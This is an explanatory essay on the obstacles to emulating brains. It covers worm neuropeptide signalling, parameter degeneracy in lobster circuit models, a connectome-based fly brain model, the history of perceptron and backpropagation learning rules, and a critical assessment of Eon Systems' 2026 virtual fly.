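The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The computer model predicted that stimulating RID would have no effect on three types of sensory neuron, but in real worms all three responded strongly. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four worms' connectomes. But the cells have receptors for peptides that RID produces, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared.

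The added genes made these worms abnormally sluggish, and when free to move they crawled at a fifth of the usual speed or less. The computer model also relied on assumptions about timing and other properties, and wrong assumptions would have lowered its score. Randi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But neither the RID result nor the finding that many directly wired pairs reliably failed to respond depends on the model. It is less clear how much of this applies to mammals. They use neuropeptides too, but a substance that drifts across a worm's head in a second would take far longer to cross a larger brain.

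The atlas predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. It has become a standard for worm models, and OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* lists it as primary data for validating the project's simulation.

### Why recordings do not settle the missing numbers

Most recordings of brain activity involve no stimulation of single neurons. Different values for a model's unknown parameters can produce the same activity, so a modeller could match many such recordings and still have the wrong values.

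Suppose that a neuron's response equals the strength of its input synapse multiplied by its own excitability, and that researchers can measure only the response.

| | Synapse strength | Excitability | Response | Response if excitability rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Recording A and B for longer under the same conditions would never tell them apart. They behave differently only when something changes their excitability, which neuromodulation does all the time in a living animal. A model of B that used A's numbers would match every recording of the resting animal but fail when the animal became hungry or alarmed. Averaging the two neurons' numbers doesn't help, because 2.5 × 2.5 is 6.25, which is wrong for both. An experimenter who raised the excitability could tell A from B straight away.

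Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, showed how large this problem is in a realistic circuit. They took a small group of neurons that drives a repeating three-part rhythm in a lobster's stomach and simplified it to three model neurons and seven synapses. They then tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

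Prinz and colleagues compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst of spikes and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the normal range for a lobster. Across these circuits, six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among circuits whose features all matched to within 10%, most of the synapse strengths varied over the whole range.

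Prinz and colleagues suggested that real lobsters might differ from one another in the same way. Mikhail Rabinovich and Thomas Nowotny, the simulation researcher at Sussex, disputed this in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioning whether a database of simulated circuits can settle how animals are built. Prinz and colleagues themselves noted that a real circuit also has to work under the influence of many neuromodulators, which might rule out many of their 452,516 simulated circuits.

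The disagreement about lobsters matters little for brain modelling. Even if every lobster had exactly the same circuit, a modeller who saw only the rhythm could not tell which of the candidate circuits produced it.

This result offers some encouragement for building human-level AI, because any set of numbers that works would do, even if it differs from the brain's own, and there may be a great many such sets. But they may still be rare among all the possible ones. Only about one in 45 of the lobster circuits worked, even though each had just three neurons, and a human-sized model has trillions of numbers to set. The team could also check each lobster circuit's rhythm automatically, whereas nobody has a comparable test for a human-sized model that is only partly right.

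Perturbation experiments narrow the choice. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives the example of a network of rhythmically active neurons. Injecting current into the network shifts the timing of its rhythm, and the size of the shift can reveal connection strengths that were not apparent from the undisturbed rhythm.

### A fly model built from wiring and simple neurons

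The best evidence that wiring alone can go a long way comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the brain model that Eon later used for its virtual fly. Each of its roughly 127,400 identical neurons follows two equations:

*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>),  d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *g* is its input. When another neuron spikes, *g* changes by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, rising if the sender is excitatory and falling if it is inhibitory. The input then fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*), and the voltage drifts back to its resting level of −52 millivolts over about 20 milliseconds (*T*). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. At these settings, a single spike would have to arrive through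 about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

The effect of one synapse, 0.275 millivolts, was the only number the team was free to choose. The other electrical values came from earlier studies, and the synapse counts and predicted transmitters came from the fly connectome.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the base of the proboscis, fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs. The model's response therefore depended on the fly's particular wiring.

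Some of its predictions were new. Flies have taste neurons called Ir94e that respond to low levels of salt, and researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to salt. In the model, they made MN9 fire less but did not stop it when the sugar signal was strong. When the team used light to activate the same neurons in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often towards a weak sugar solution but still extended it towards a strong one.

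The model did equally well on grooming, a behaviour that uses a different circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antennae connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, the first with 103 synapses and the second with 78. Only the first group strongly activated aBN1 in the model, and recordings from real flies showed the same result, although one would expect both groups to activate it from the synapse counts alone. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that hold aBN1 back, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this yet.

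Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were consistent with experiments. But most of those predictions came from a single screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron one by one in living flies and watched whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

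The model predicted the result correctly for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But always predicting no movement would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. The model's ability to identify the types that did move it is more informative. It found 10 of those 14, with only one false positive, though stronger simulated stimulation produced five more. Excluding the screen, Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy, which is a fairer summary and still impressive for such a simple model.

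The model's failures follow from what it omits. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In real flies, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom moves the proboscis, probably because it switches off another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this. Another neuron, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but hardly at all in the model. Disabling a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, only in Usnea, made flies behave as if the whole neuron were silent. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the model does not include.

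The model also leaves out electrical synapses, the shapes of neurons, neurons that do not spike, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues warn that its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Its connections never change, so it can't learn.

The fly and worm teams asked very different questions, so their results need not contradict each other. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a signal would get from a sense organ to a particular output neuron along a fairly short path. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons would respond, and compared the exact sizes of the responses. Many worm neurons also send graded signals, which are harder to represent with a simple threshold. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm atlas as a reason to expect their model to fail in circuits that rely heavily on signalling outside synapses. Wiring and transmitter types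 can predict some reflexes well, but nobody has shown that they can predict what a whole brain does over minutes or hours.

### What researchers cannot yet record

One way to fill the gaps would be to record every spike of every neuron while an animal behaves normally. Nobody can do this for any species, even a worm, and each recording method has an important limitation.

| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Speed | Main weakness |
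|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging | About half of a worm's, 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, or 1 million in a mouse | Usually 1 to 30 images a second | Misses individual spikes in many neurons |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands in larval zebrafish | Close to fast enough for spikes | Short recordings |
| Electrode probes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Milliseconds | Samples only the cells near the probe |
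| Patch clamping | About three | Milliseconds | Needs an electrode on each cell |

A million neurons is only about 1% of a mouse's brain. Recordings are also short. In one of the largest worm datasets, researchers followed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, though a worm lives for about two weeks. They imaged about 150 neurons in the head 1.7 times a second.

Chemical signals are even harder to follow. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified in laboratory tests 461 pairings of a peptide with a receptor it can activate. Modellers can use these pairings to work out which signals are possible, but not when a neuron releases a peptide or how far the peptide spreads. Researchers still lack good tools for observing this in a living worm.

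Another approach is to give up on parameters and learn to predict activity. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and used them to train artificial neural networks, which could predict a worm's activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how the errors shrank with more data, and estimate that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Recording that many animals is feasible with worms but hard to imagine with mammals. The networks also received no data on what the worm was sensing, so they could not predict how it would react to a new stimulus.

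Activity is also harder to record in larger brains. Light can penetrate only about 750 micrometres into brain tissue with current techniques, according to Asterisk, so among the usual laboratory animals only worms, flies and larval zebrafish have brains small enough to image whole. Mapping the wiring doesn't have this problem because it uses dead tissue. If mapping gets cheaper, researchers may one day have the complete wiring of a mouse brain but recordings of activity from only a small part of it.

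The gap is wider for humans. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues about "digital twins", models of one living person's brain that scientists would keep updating with new measurements. Zhang and colleagues argue that such models are limited more by how finely, completely and often scientists can measure the brain than by how many neurons a computer can run. They propose grading models by the data behind them, and by that standard they class today's systems as only partial counterparts of a brain. They expect future twins to combine synapse-level maps of small samples, statistical estimates for larger regions, and MRI scans of the individual.

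Human-level AI doesn't require a copy of one person, so a team could combine measurements from thousands of people, some of them dead, and would not need to keep the model up to date. This weakens the review's argument as applied to AI, but the problem remains. Worm researchers already combine data from many genetically near-identical animals and still lack most of the numbers they need. Combining data is also risky because as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and an average of two working circuits may not work.

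### Whether small animals could supply the answers

Zanichelli and colleagues accept most of these points but think researchers can get around them. They propose starting with worms, fish and flies, which are small enough to measure thoroughly. A team would record the activity of an animal's whole brain, stimulate its neurons one by one, and then map the wiring and molecules of that same brain. With enough of these matched datasets, researchers could learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. They could then apply what they learned to a mouse or human brain, where they can map the structure but can't record most of the activity.

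This plan depends on the molecular labels that expansion microscopy can add to a map. The labels would help with the problem of neurons A and B by giving separate evidence about strength and excitability. But expansion microscopy does not yet work reliably in worms, because their tough outer layer keeps out many of the chemicals.

Perturbation experiments are further along. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to learn how every one turns its inputs into outputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, and as of September 2025 they had not published a detailed budget. In Asterisk, a researcher who is trying to build a worm simulation also argues that the tools are finally good enough. The researcher would record thousands of worms and use machine learning to infer the strength of each connection and the electrical properties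 of each neuron. If those recordings were mostly passive, they would leave the same ambiguity as in the lobster circuits, so the method would probably need perturbations as well.

The plan is sensible for worms and flies, but its weak point is the step to mammals. A rule that works in flies might fail in mice, whose neurons are larger and have different combinations of channels and receptors. Without recordings from most of the mouse's brain, researchers would find it hard to tell whether the rule had failed. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves warn that the worm's graded signals and heavy use of signalling outside synapses may limit what researchers can learn from it about other animals.

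Researchers also still disagree about how much biological detail a brain model needs, including whether it must represent glial cells, hormones or even the shapes of individual proteins. Existing evidence suggests that the answer depends on the model's purpose. The fly model predicts some feeding reflexes with almost none of these details, while neuropeptides clearly affect how signals travel through a worm.

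Zanichelli and colleagues regard this as an experimental question. A team could build a very detailed model of a worm, remove one kind of detail at a time, and see when the behaviour goes wrong, though the full model would first have to behave like a worm.

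## Learning rules, from the perceptron to the brain

If every missing number in a model of an animal's brain were filled in, the model might behave as the animal did when it was measured, but it could not learn without a rule for changing its connections. Human-level AI needs such a rule because people learn most of the skills they use in intellectual work. Engineers have had a very effective rule for artificial networks since the 1980s, but neuroscientists still do not know which rules the brain uses.

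### From fixed switches to the perceptron

McCulloch and Pitts's model neuron of 1943 is either on or off. At each time step it counts its active excitatory inputs and fires if the count reaches a threshold, but a single active inhibitory input stops it from firing. With two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2, it computes AND, firing only if both inputs are on. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. Anyone building a network of these neurons has to work out the wiring in advance.

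Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, objected in *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) that such models needed more exact wiring and timing than real nervous systems have, and he thought that no refinement would fix this. He assumed instead that the most important networks are largely random at birth, differ between individuals, and change with experience. On this view, the brain stores a tendency to respond in a certain way, rather than a picture of what it has seen, and that tendency lies in its connections.

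His team built the Mark I perceptron at the end of the 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a room-sized machine with 400 light sensors in a 20 × 20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit received up to 40 connections from the sensors, which the team wired at random and kept fixed. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change. A small motor set the strength, or weight, of each one by turning a variable resistor.

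The 1958 demonstration had shown that the perceptron could distinguish left from right, but it classed two images as alike if they covered many of the same sensors, whatever their outlines. Olazaran notes that it therefore could not have distinguished triangles from squares of about the same size if they had appeared at random on the left or right.

Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition", and said the model was far from complete. He also complained that the newspapers, which had promised a thinking machine, had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

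### Learning AND, and failing at XOR

In the 1958 design, an association unit's signals grew stronger the more it was active. Rosenblatt's better-known rule, which corrects mistakes, came in 1960, according to Olazaran. A trainer shows the machine a pattern, compares each response unit's output with the correct one, and changes every weight leading to that unit:

change in weight = step size × (correct output − actual output) × input

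If the unit did not fire when it should have, the weights of its active inputs go up. If it fired when it should not have, they go down. The weights of inactive inputs stay the same.

In this example, a unit with two inputs has to learn AND. Its weights start at 2 and 0, and it fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is above 1.5. The step size is 1.

| Inputs | Weights | Sum | Fires? | Should it fire? | New weights |
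|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | Yes | No | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | No | Yes | 2, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2 | Yes | No | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | 1, 1 |

The unit never makes a mistake on the other two patterns, (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the table omits them. After three corrections it gets all four patterns right.

Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights solves the problem, the rule will find a solution in a finite number of steps, wherever the weights start, as long as every pattern keeps coming back. In the full version, the threshold can change too. Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said he had not believed the claim at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

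The theorem is no help when no such weights exist. Exclusive or (XOR) requires the unit to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. With weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> and a threshold *θ*, the four patterns require:

- (0, 0), silent: 0 ≤ *θ*
- (1, 0), fires: *w*<sub>1</sub> > *θ*
- (0, 1), fires: *w*<sub>2</sub> > *θ*
- (1, 1), silent: *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *θ*

Adding the second and third lines gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *θ*. This contradicts the fourth line.

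One extra unit solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's sum. If both input weights are 1, the sums for the four patterns are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly. Engineers call this a hidden unit because it is neither an input nor an output.

Researchers knew in the early 1960s that hidden units would help, but they had no good rule for training them. The trainer knows the correct output but not what each hidden unit should have done. Working out which parts of a network caused an error is called the credit assignment problem.

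### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. They asked what a machine like Rosenblatt's could do if each association unit received input from only a small part of the image. They thought parallel computation was interesting only if it combined many simple, local results. Rosenblatt's machine could compute XOR if one of its association units received both inputs, though people often remember the book as a proof that perceptrons can't.

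One problem they studied was parity, or deciding whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even. XOR is parity for two points. They proved that a perceptron could compute parity only if at least one association unit took input from every point in the image, however large the image was.

Another was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof is short if each unit receives input from only a small circle. Take a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any unit to cover both. The machine's weighted sum has to be below its threshold. A change at the left end joins the pieces, so the units there have to push the sum above the threshold. A different change at the right end also joins them, so the units there have to do the same. Making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. But the units at each end receive the same input as when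 only that end was changed, so the sum rises even further and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can tell just by looking whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This defends the perceptron well as a model of perception, but less well as a route to human-level AI, because a person can count the dots one by one, and the simple perceptron had no way of working through a problem in steps.

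Minsky and Papert's case against extending the perceptron to several trainable layers was an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", not a proof. They called testing this judgement an important research problem. The later success of networks with several trainable layers showed that the judgement was wrong.

### Did the book end the funding?

Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and his dates do not fit well with the usual story that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks. Papert (1988) wrote that the standard history gave him a role in a romantic story rather like a fairy tale.

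A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966 and started building a robot controlled by symbolic programs. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved on to antennas and telephone systems by about the same time. Marvin Denicoff, who helped fund neural network research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. American science budgets had also been growing more slowly since about 1965. The Mansfield Amendment then restricted the Pentagon's 1970 research budget to work of direct military use, and a colleague at Cornell blamed it for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants. In his final years, Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

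The book's publication therefore can't have caused most of the decline, though its main arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s and may have contributed then. The book probably did more to discourage a recovery. Minsky himself claimed that it had put a stop to papers on perceptrons.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that people came to read the book *Perceptrons* as fatal to all neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming established and needed to justify its position. Olazaran's evidence on timing and money supports this. His broader claim, that neither side had the better technical case, is less convincing because his method treats technical superiority as a result of winning a controversy and so rules it out as a cause. None of the perceptron groups could train hidden units well, which was a serious technical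 problem.

### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation solved that problem by calculating an error for each hidden unit. It extends a rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff published in 1960, a few months after Rosenblatt's. Their rule measures the error before the threshold turns the sum into a yes or no, so larger mistakes lead to larger corrections. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, so that a small change in a weight changes the result only slightly.

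1. The network processes an input and produces an output.
2. The program compares this with the correct output and calculates an error for each output unit.
3. It works backwards through the network. To find a hidden unit's error, it multiplies the error of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection between them, and adds up the results. It then scales the total by how sensitive the hidden unit's output is to its input.
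4. It changes each weight by the step size × the error of the receiving unit × the input.

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1, and the first output is too low by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. Before scaling, the hidden unit's error is 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.1 = 0.5. The hidden unit should have been more active, because this would have reduced the first output's error more than it increased the second's.

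A cruder method would change one weight slightly, run the network again to see whether the error fell, and then try the next weight. A network with a billion weights would need a billion runs to adjust every weight once. Backpropagation finds all the corrections in one backward pass, which takes only a few times as much computation as running the network forwards.

The method is harder to imagine in a brain. The weights 2 and −1 in the calculation above would be the strengths of synapses that carry signals from the hidden cell to the output cells. Chemical synapses mostly work in one direction, so an error signal would have to return through other synapses, whose strengths would have to match the first set and keep matching as both changed. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. No known biological mechanism could guarantee a perfect match, according to *Structural Plasticity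 as Active Inference* (2025). *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists two further objections, that backpropagation has to coordinate the whole network and that it has to send information over long distances.

### Could the brain do something similar?

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the match does not have to be perfect. In their method, feedback alignment, errors return through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adjust until this feedback pushes them in roughly the right direction. The method worked well on small problems, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it did far worse than backpropagation at classifying a large, varied set of photographs. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues came close to backpropagation's results by letting the return weights learn to match the forward ones. This weakens the weight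 transport objection considerably, since a brain might learn the match too.

Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues proposed another solution in *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020). They suggested that the cortex's many feedback connections nudge neurons towards better activity, rather than carrying a separate error signal, and that each synapse changes according to the difference the nudge makes. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio had already shown in 2017 how this could work in an artificial network. Their network settles once by itself and once with its output pushed slightly towards the correct answer. Each connection then changes according to how the activity of the two units it joins differs between the two cases, so it needs no information from elsewhere. The 2020 proposal was plausible, but there was little direct evidence for it from living brains.

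The best evidence so far that brains can send a tailored signal to each neuron comes from mice. According to MIT, neuroscientists had doubted this and had trouble testing it because they rarely know what one neuron contributes to a behaviour. Valerio Francioni and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (2026) by using a brain-computer interface, which links the activity of chosen neurons directly to success at a task. They found signals in the dendrites of single neurons that carried information about reward and error. A signal's sign depended on the neuron's role in the task, and the signals predicted how activity would change as the mouse learned. The mice learned less well when the team used light to disrupt these signals.

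This is strong evidence that the cortex can send different learning signals to different neurons. It does not show that backpropagation produces those signals, since several other learning methods also tailor signals to individual neurons. The interface also made the link between neurons and the result unusually direct, whereas in ordinary behaviour many layers of cells may lie between them.

Researchers still disagree about whether backpropagation is compatible with the brain's biology. Many have believed that it is not since Francis Crick criticised the idea in 1989. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* rejects this belief and points to several long-standing proposals for reconciling the two. The survey *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) suggests that feedback and neuromodulators together might solve the credit assignment problem.

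No such proposal has yet replaced backpropagation in practice. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) compared many families of neural network and found that the largest ones still learn by backpropagation or something close to it. Even networks of spiking neurons usually need an approximation of backpropagation to learn at scale. Hardware may be part of the reason, because AI chips are designed for large blocks of uniform arithmetic and handle scattered local updates poorly. A learning rule that performs badly on these chips might therefore still work well in a brain.

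### Plasticity in living brains

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. In its simplest form:

change in strength = step size × sender's activity × receiver's activity

It is easy to imagine a synapse following Hebb's rule, because the rule uses only the activity of the two cells the synapse connects. But the rule has no term for error, so it strengthens connections that produce wrong responses as readily as those that produce right ones. It is also unstable, because stronger connections cause more firing, which strengthens them further. One version of Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron dealt with this instability by letting active units gain strength only when inactive ones lost it.

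In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that bursts of stimulation in a rabbit's hippocampus, a region important for memory, strengthened synapses for hours. Experimenters have since found several kinds of plasticity, which work over very different lengths of time.

| Kind of plasticity | What changes the synapse | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-timing | The order in which the two cells fire | Tens of milliseconds |
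| Dopamine-gated | Activity at the synapse, followed by dopamine | About two seconds |
| Behavioural-timescale | A long burst of voltage in the receiving cell's dendrites | Several seconds |
| Synaptic scaling | Too much or too little activity in the cell overall | Hours to days |

Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo measured the spike-timing rule in 1998 in rat neurons growing in a dish. A synapse got stronger if the sending cell fired up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fired just after. But some synapses in electric fish follow nearly the opposite rule, so a modeller can't measure one kind of synapse and apply the result to all the others.

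Dopamine-gated plasticity could help explain how animals learn from delayed rewards. In 2014 Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in slices of mouse brain that synapses grew if dopamine arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after they were active. A recently active synapse apparently keeps a temporary trace, which dopamine can turn into a lasting change. However, dopamine reaches many cells at once, so it can signal that something went well but not which neurons were responsible.

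The choice of model neuron also limits the choice of learning rule. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that a local rule makes sense only if the model keeps the timing the rule depends on. For example, a team that represents each neuron by its average firing rate can't use a rule based on the order of single spikes.

### Why a map does not reveal the rule

A connectome records a brain's connections at one moment, but how those connections change depends on the learning rule. Suppose two synapses each have a strength of 1, and one follows Hebb's rule while the other follows the perceptron rule. At each synapse, both cells fire when the receiving cell should have stayed silent. With a step size of 1, Hebb's rule raises the strength to 2 because both cells were active, while the perceptron rule lowers it to 0 because the receiving cell fired in error. Before this change, the two synapses could have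 looked the same under a microscope, and their cells could have behaved identically in every recording.

Comparing maps made before and after learning would not show which learning rule the brain uses, because mapping kills the animal and no two animals have the same wiring. Experimenters have to follow the same synapses in a living animal, record the cells on both sides, track chemical signals such as dopamine, and interfere with each in turn. They can do parts of this for small numbers of synapses. Molecular labels like those expansion microscopy can add might help by showing which synapses share a rule.

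A team that only wanted useful AI could avoid the problem by taking the wiring from a brain and training it with backpropagation, as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's visual system. That might work, but the brain would supply only the initial structure, and the learning rule would come from engineering.

### Development and evolution

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. He estimated that about sixty people could write the programs for an adult-level machine in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away, and he wanted a faster method. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter would try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be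 faster.

Rosenblatt similarly assumed that networks are largely random at birth. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued against this assumption in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt, so these animals can't be learning such skills from scratch. In his view, evolution has already provided much of what engineers achieve by training a network.

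Zador also calculated that genes can't specify all of the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, so it can hold about 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain, such as which types of cell should connect. The calculation does not show how much of the finished brain comes from these rules and how much from experience or chance.

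Instead of copying trillions of synapses, a team could try to copy the short set of rules that builds them, starting with the human genome, which is already in a database. The team would have to simulate how cells divide, move and connect as they build a brain, which nobody can do for a mammal. Mapping a newborn's brain would avoid that step, but a newborn already has most of the neurons it will ever have, so its brain would be nearly as hard to map as an adult's. The team would also need the rules by which a child's brain learns and by which its synapses form and disappear. The model would then have to learn as a child does, which would take far longer than a real childhood at the speed of today's brain-sized simulations.

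## How to test whether a brain model works

Even if a team filled in the wiring, the missing numbers and the learning rules, it would still have to test whether its model was right. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence, because many different mechanisms can produce it and the builders may have trained part of the system to do so. A simulated fruit fly that became famous in March 2026 had both problems.

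### Eon's virtual fly

In Eon Systems' video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean off virtual dust, and then eats, while a display beside it shows neurons lighting up. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted the video and, in his original statement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Within days, chief executive Michael Andregg went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), calling the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

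The Verge's reporter could not work out what the 91% meant. It matches the share of testable predictions that Shiu and colleagues reported as correct in 2024 for their brain model, which had no body. If Andregg took the figure from there, it does not describe the behaviour in the video.

Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It lists the parts, nearly all of which other researchers had already published.

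| Part | Where it came from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | The 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues | Passes spikes between simple neurons wired like a fly's |
| Vision | The 2024 model by Lappalainen and colleagues | Predicts the activity of neurons in the visual system |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, second version | Provides 87 joints, copied from an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Walking | NeuroMechFly's controllers, slightly modified | Moves the legs as a walking fly does |
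| Physics | MuJoCo, a simulation program | Calculates forces and contact |

Eon's contribution was to join the parts. Its program repeats four steps, each time advancing the simulation by 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond.
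3. The program reads a handful of output neurons and turns their activity into commands for the body.
4. The body's controllers carry out the commands, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. In Eon's fly, one called oDN1 sets the forward speed, two others steer, and another group starts grooming. MN9, the proboscis neuron from the 2024 tests, starts feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and they work in networks. Eon Systems compares its shortcut to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

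Accounts differ on how much training this involved. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the parts by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* describes walking and grooming as hard-coded routines. Eon's own post fully supports neither account. It says the body's controllers had learned by imitating real flies, and the team set by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. It mentions reinforcement learning as another way to set those strengths, and as the method used to train the controllers of a different simulated fly, which Eon did not use.

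On any of these accounts, the brain model supplied signals for speed and direction, and the controllers worked out how to move the six legs. In a real fly, the nerve cord does much of that work, but Eon's model does not include one. Vision also had little influence on what the simulated fly did, and Eon calls it "decorative". According to Carboncopies Foundation, the glowing activity in the video came from this visual model.

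### Objections from neuroscientists

Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network joined to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Eon had not published enough detail for him to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. His laboratory had already shown that realistic movement doesn't require a map of the brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies under the control of an artificial neural network trained on the movements of real flies.

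The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected that good controllers can hide a bad brain model by turning noisy or badly timed signals into tidy steps. The virtual world may also have been so simple that the simulated fly had only one sensible action at each moment, in which case a short script could have produced the same behaviour.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg had also acknowledged in his announcement that the fly can't form long-term memories, and that his team could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body along with the brain.

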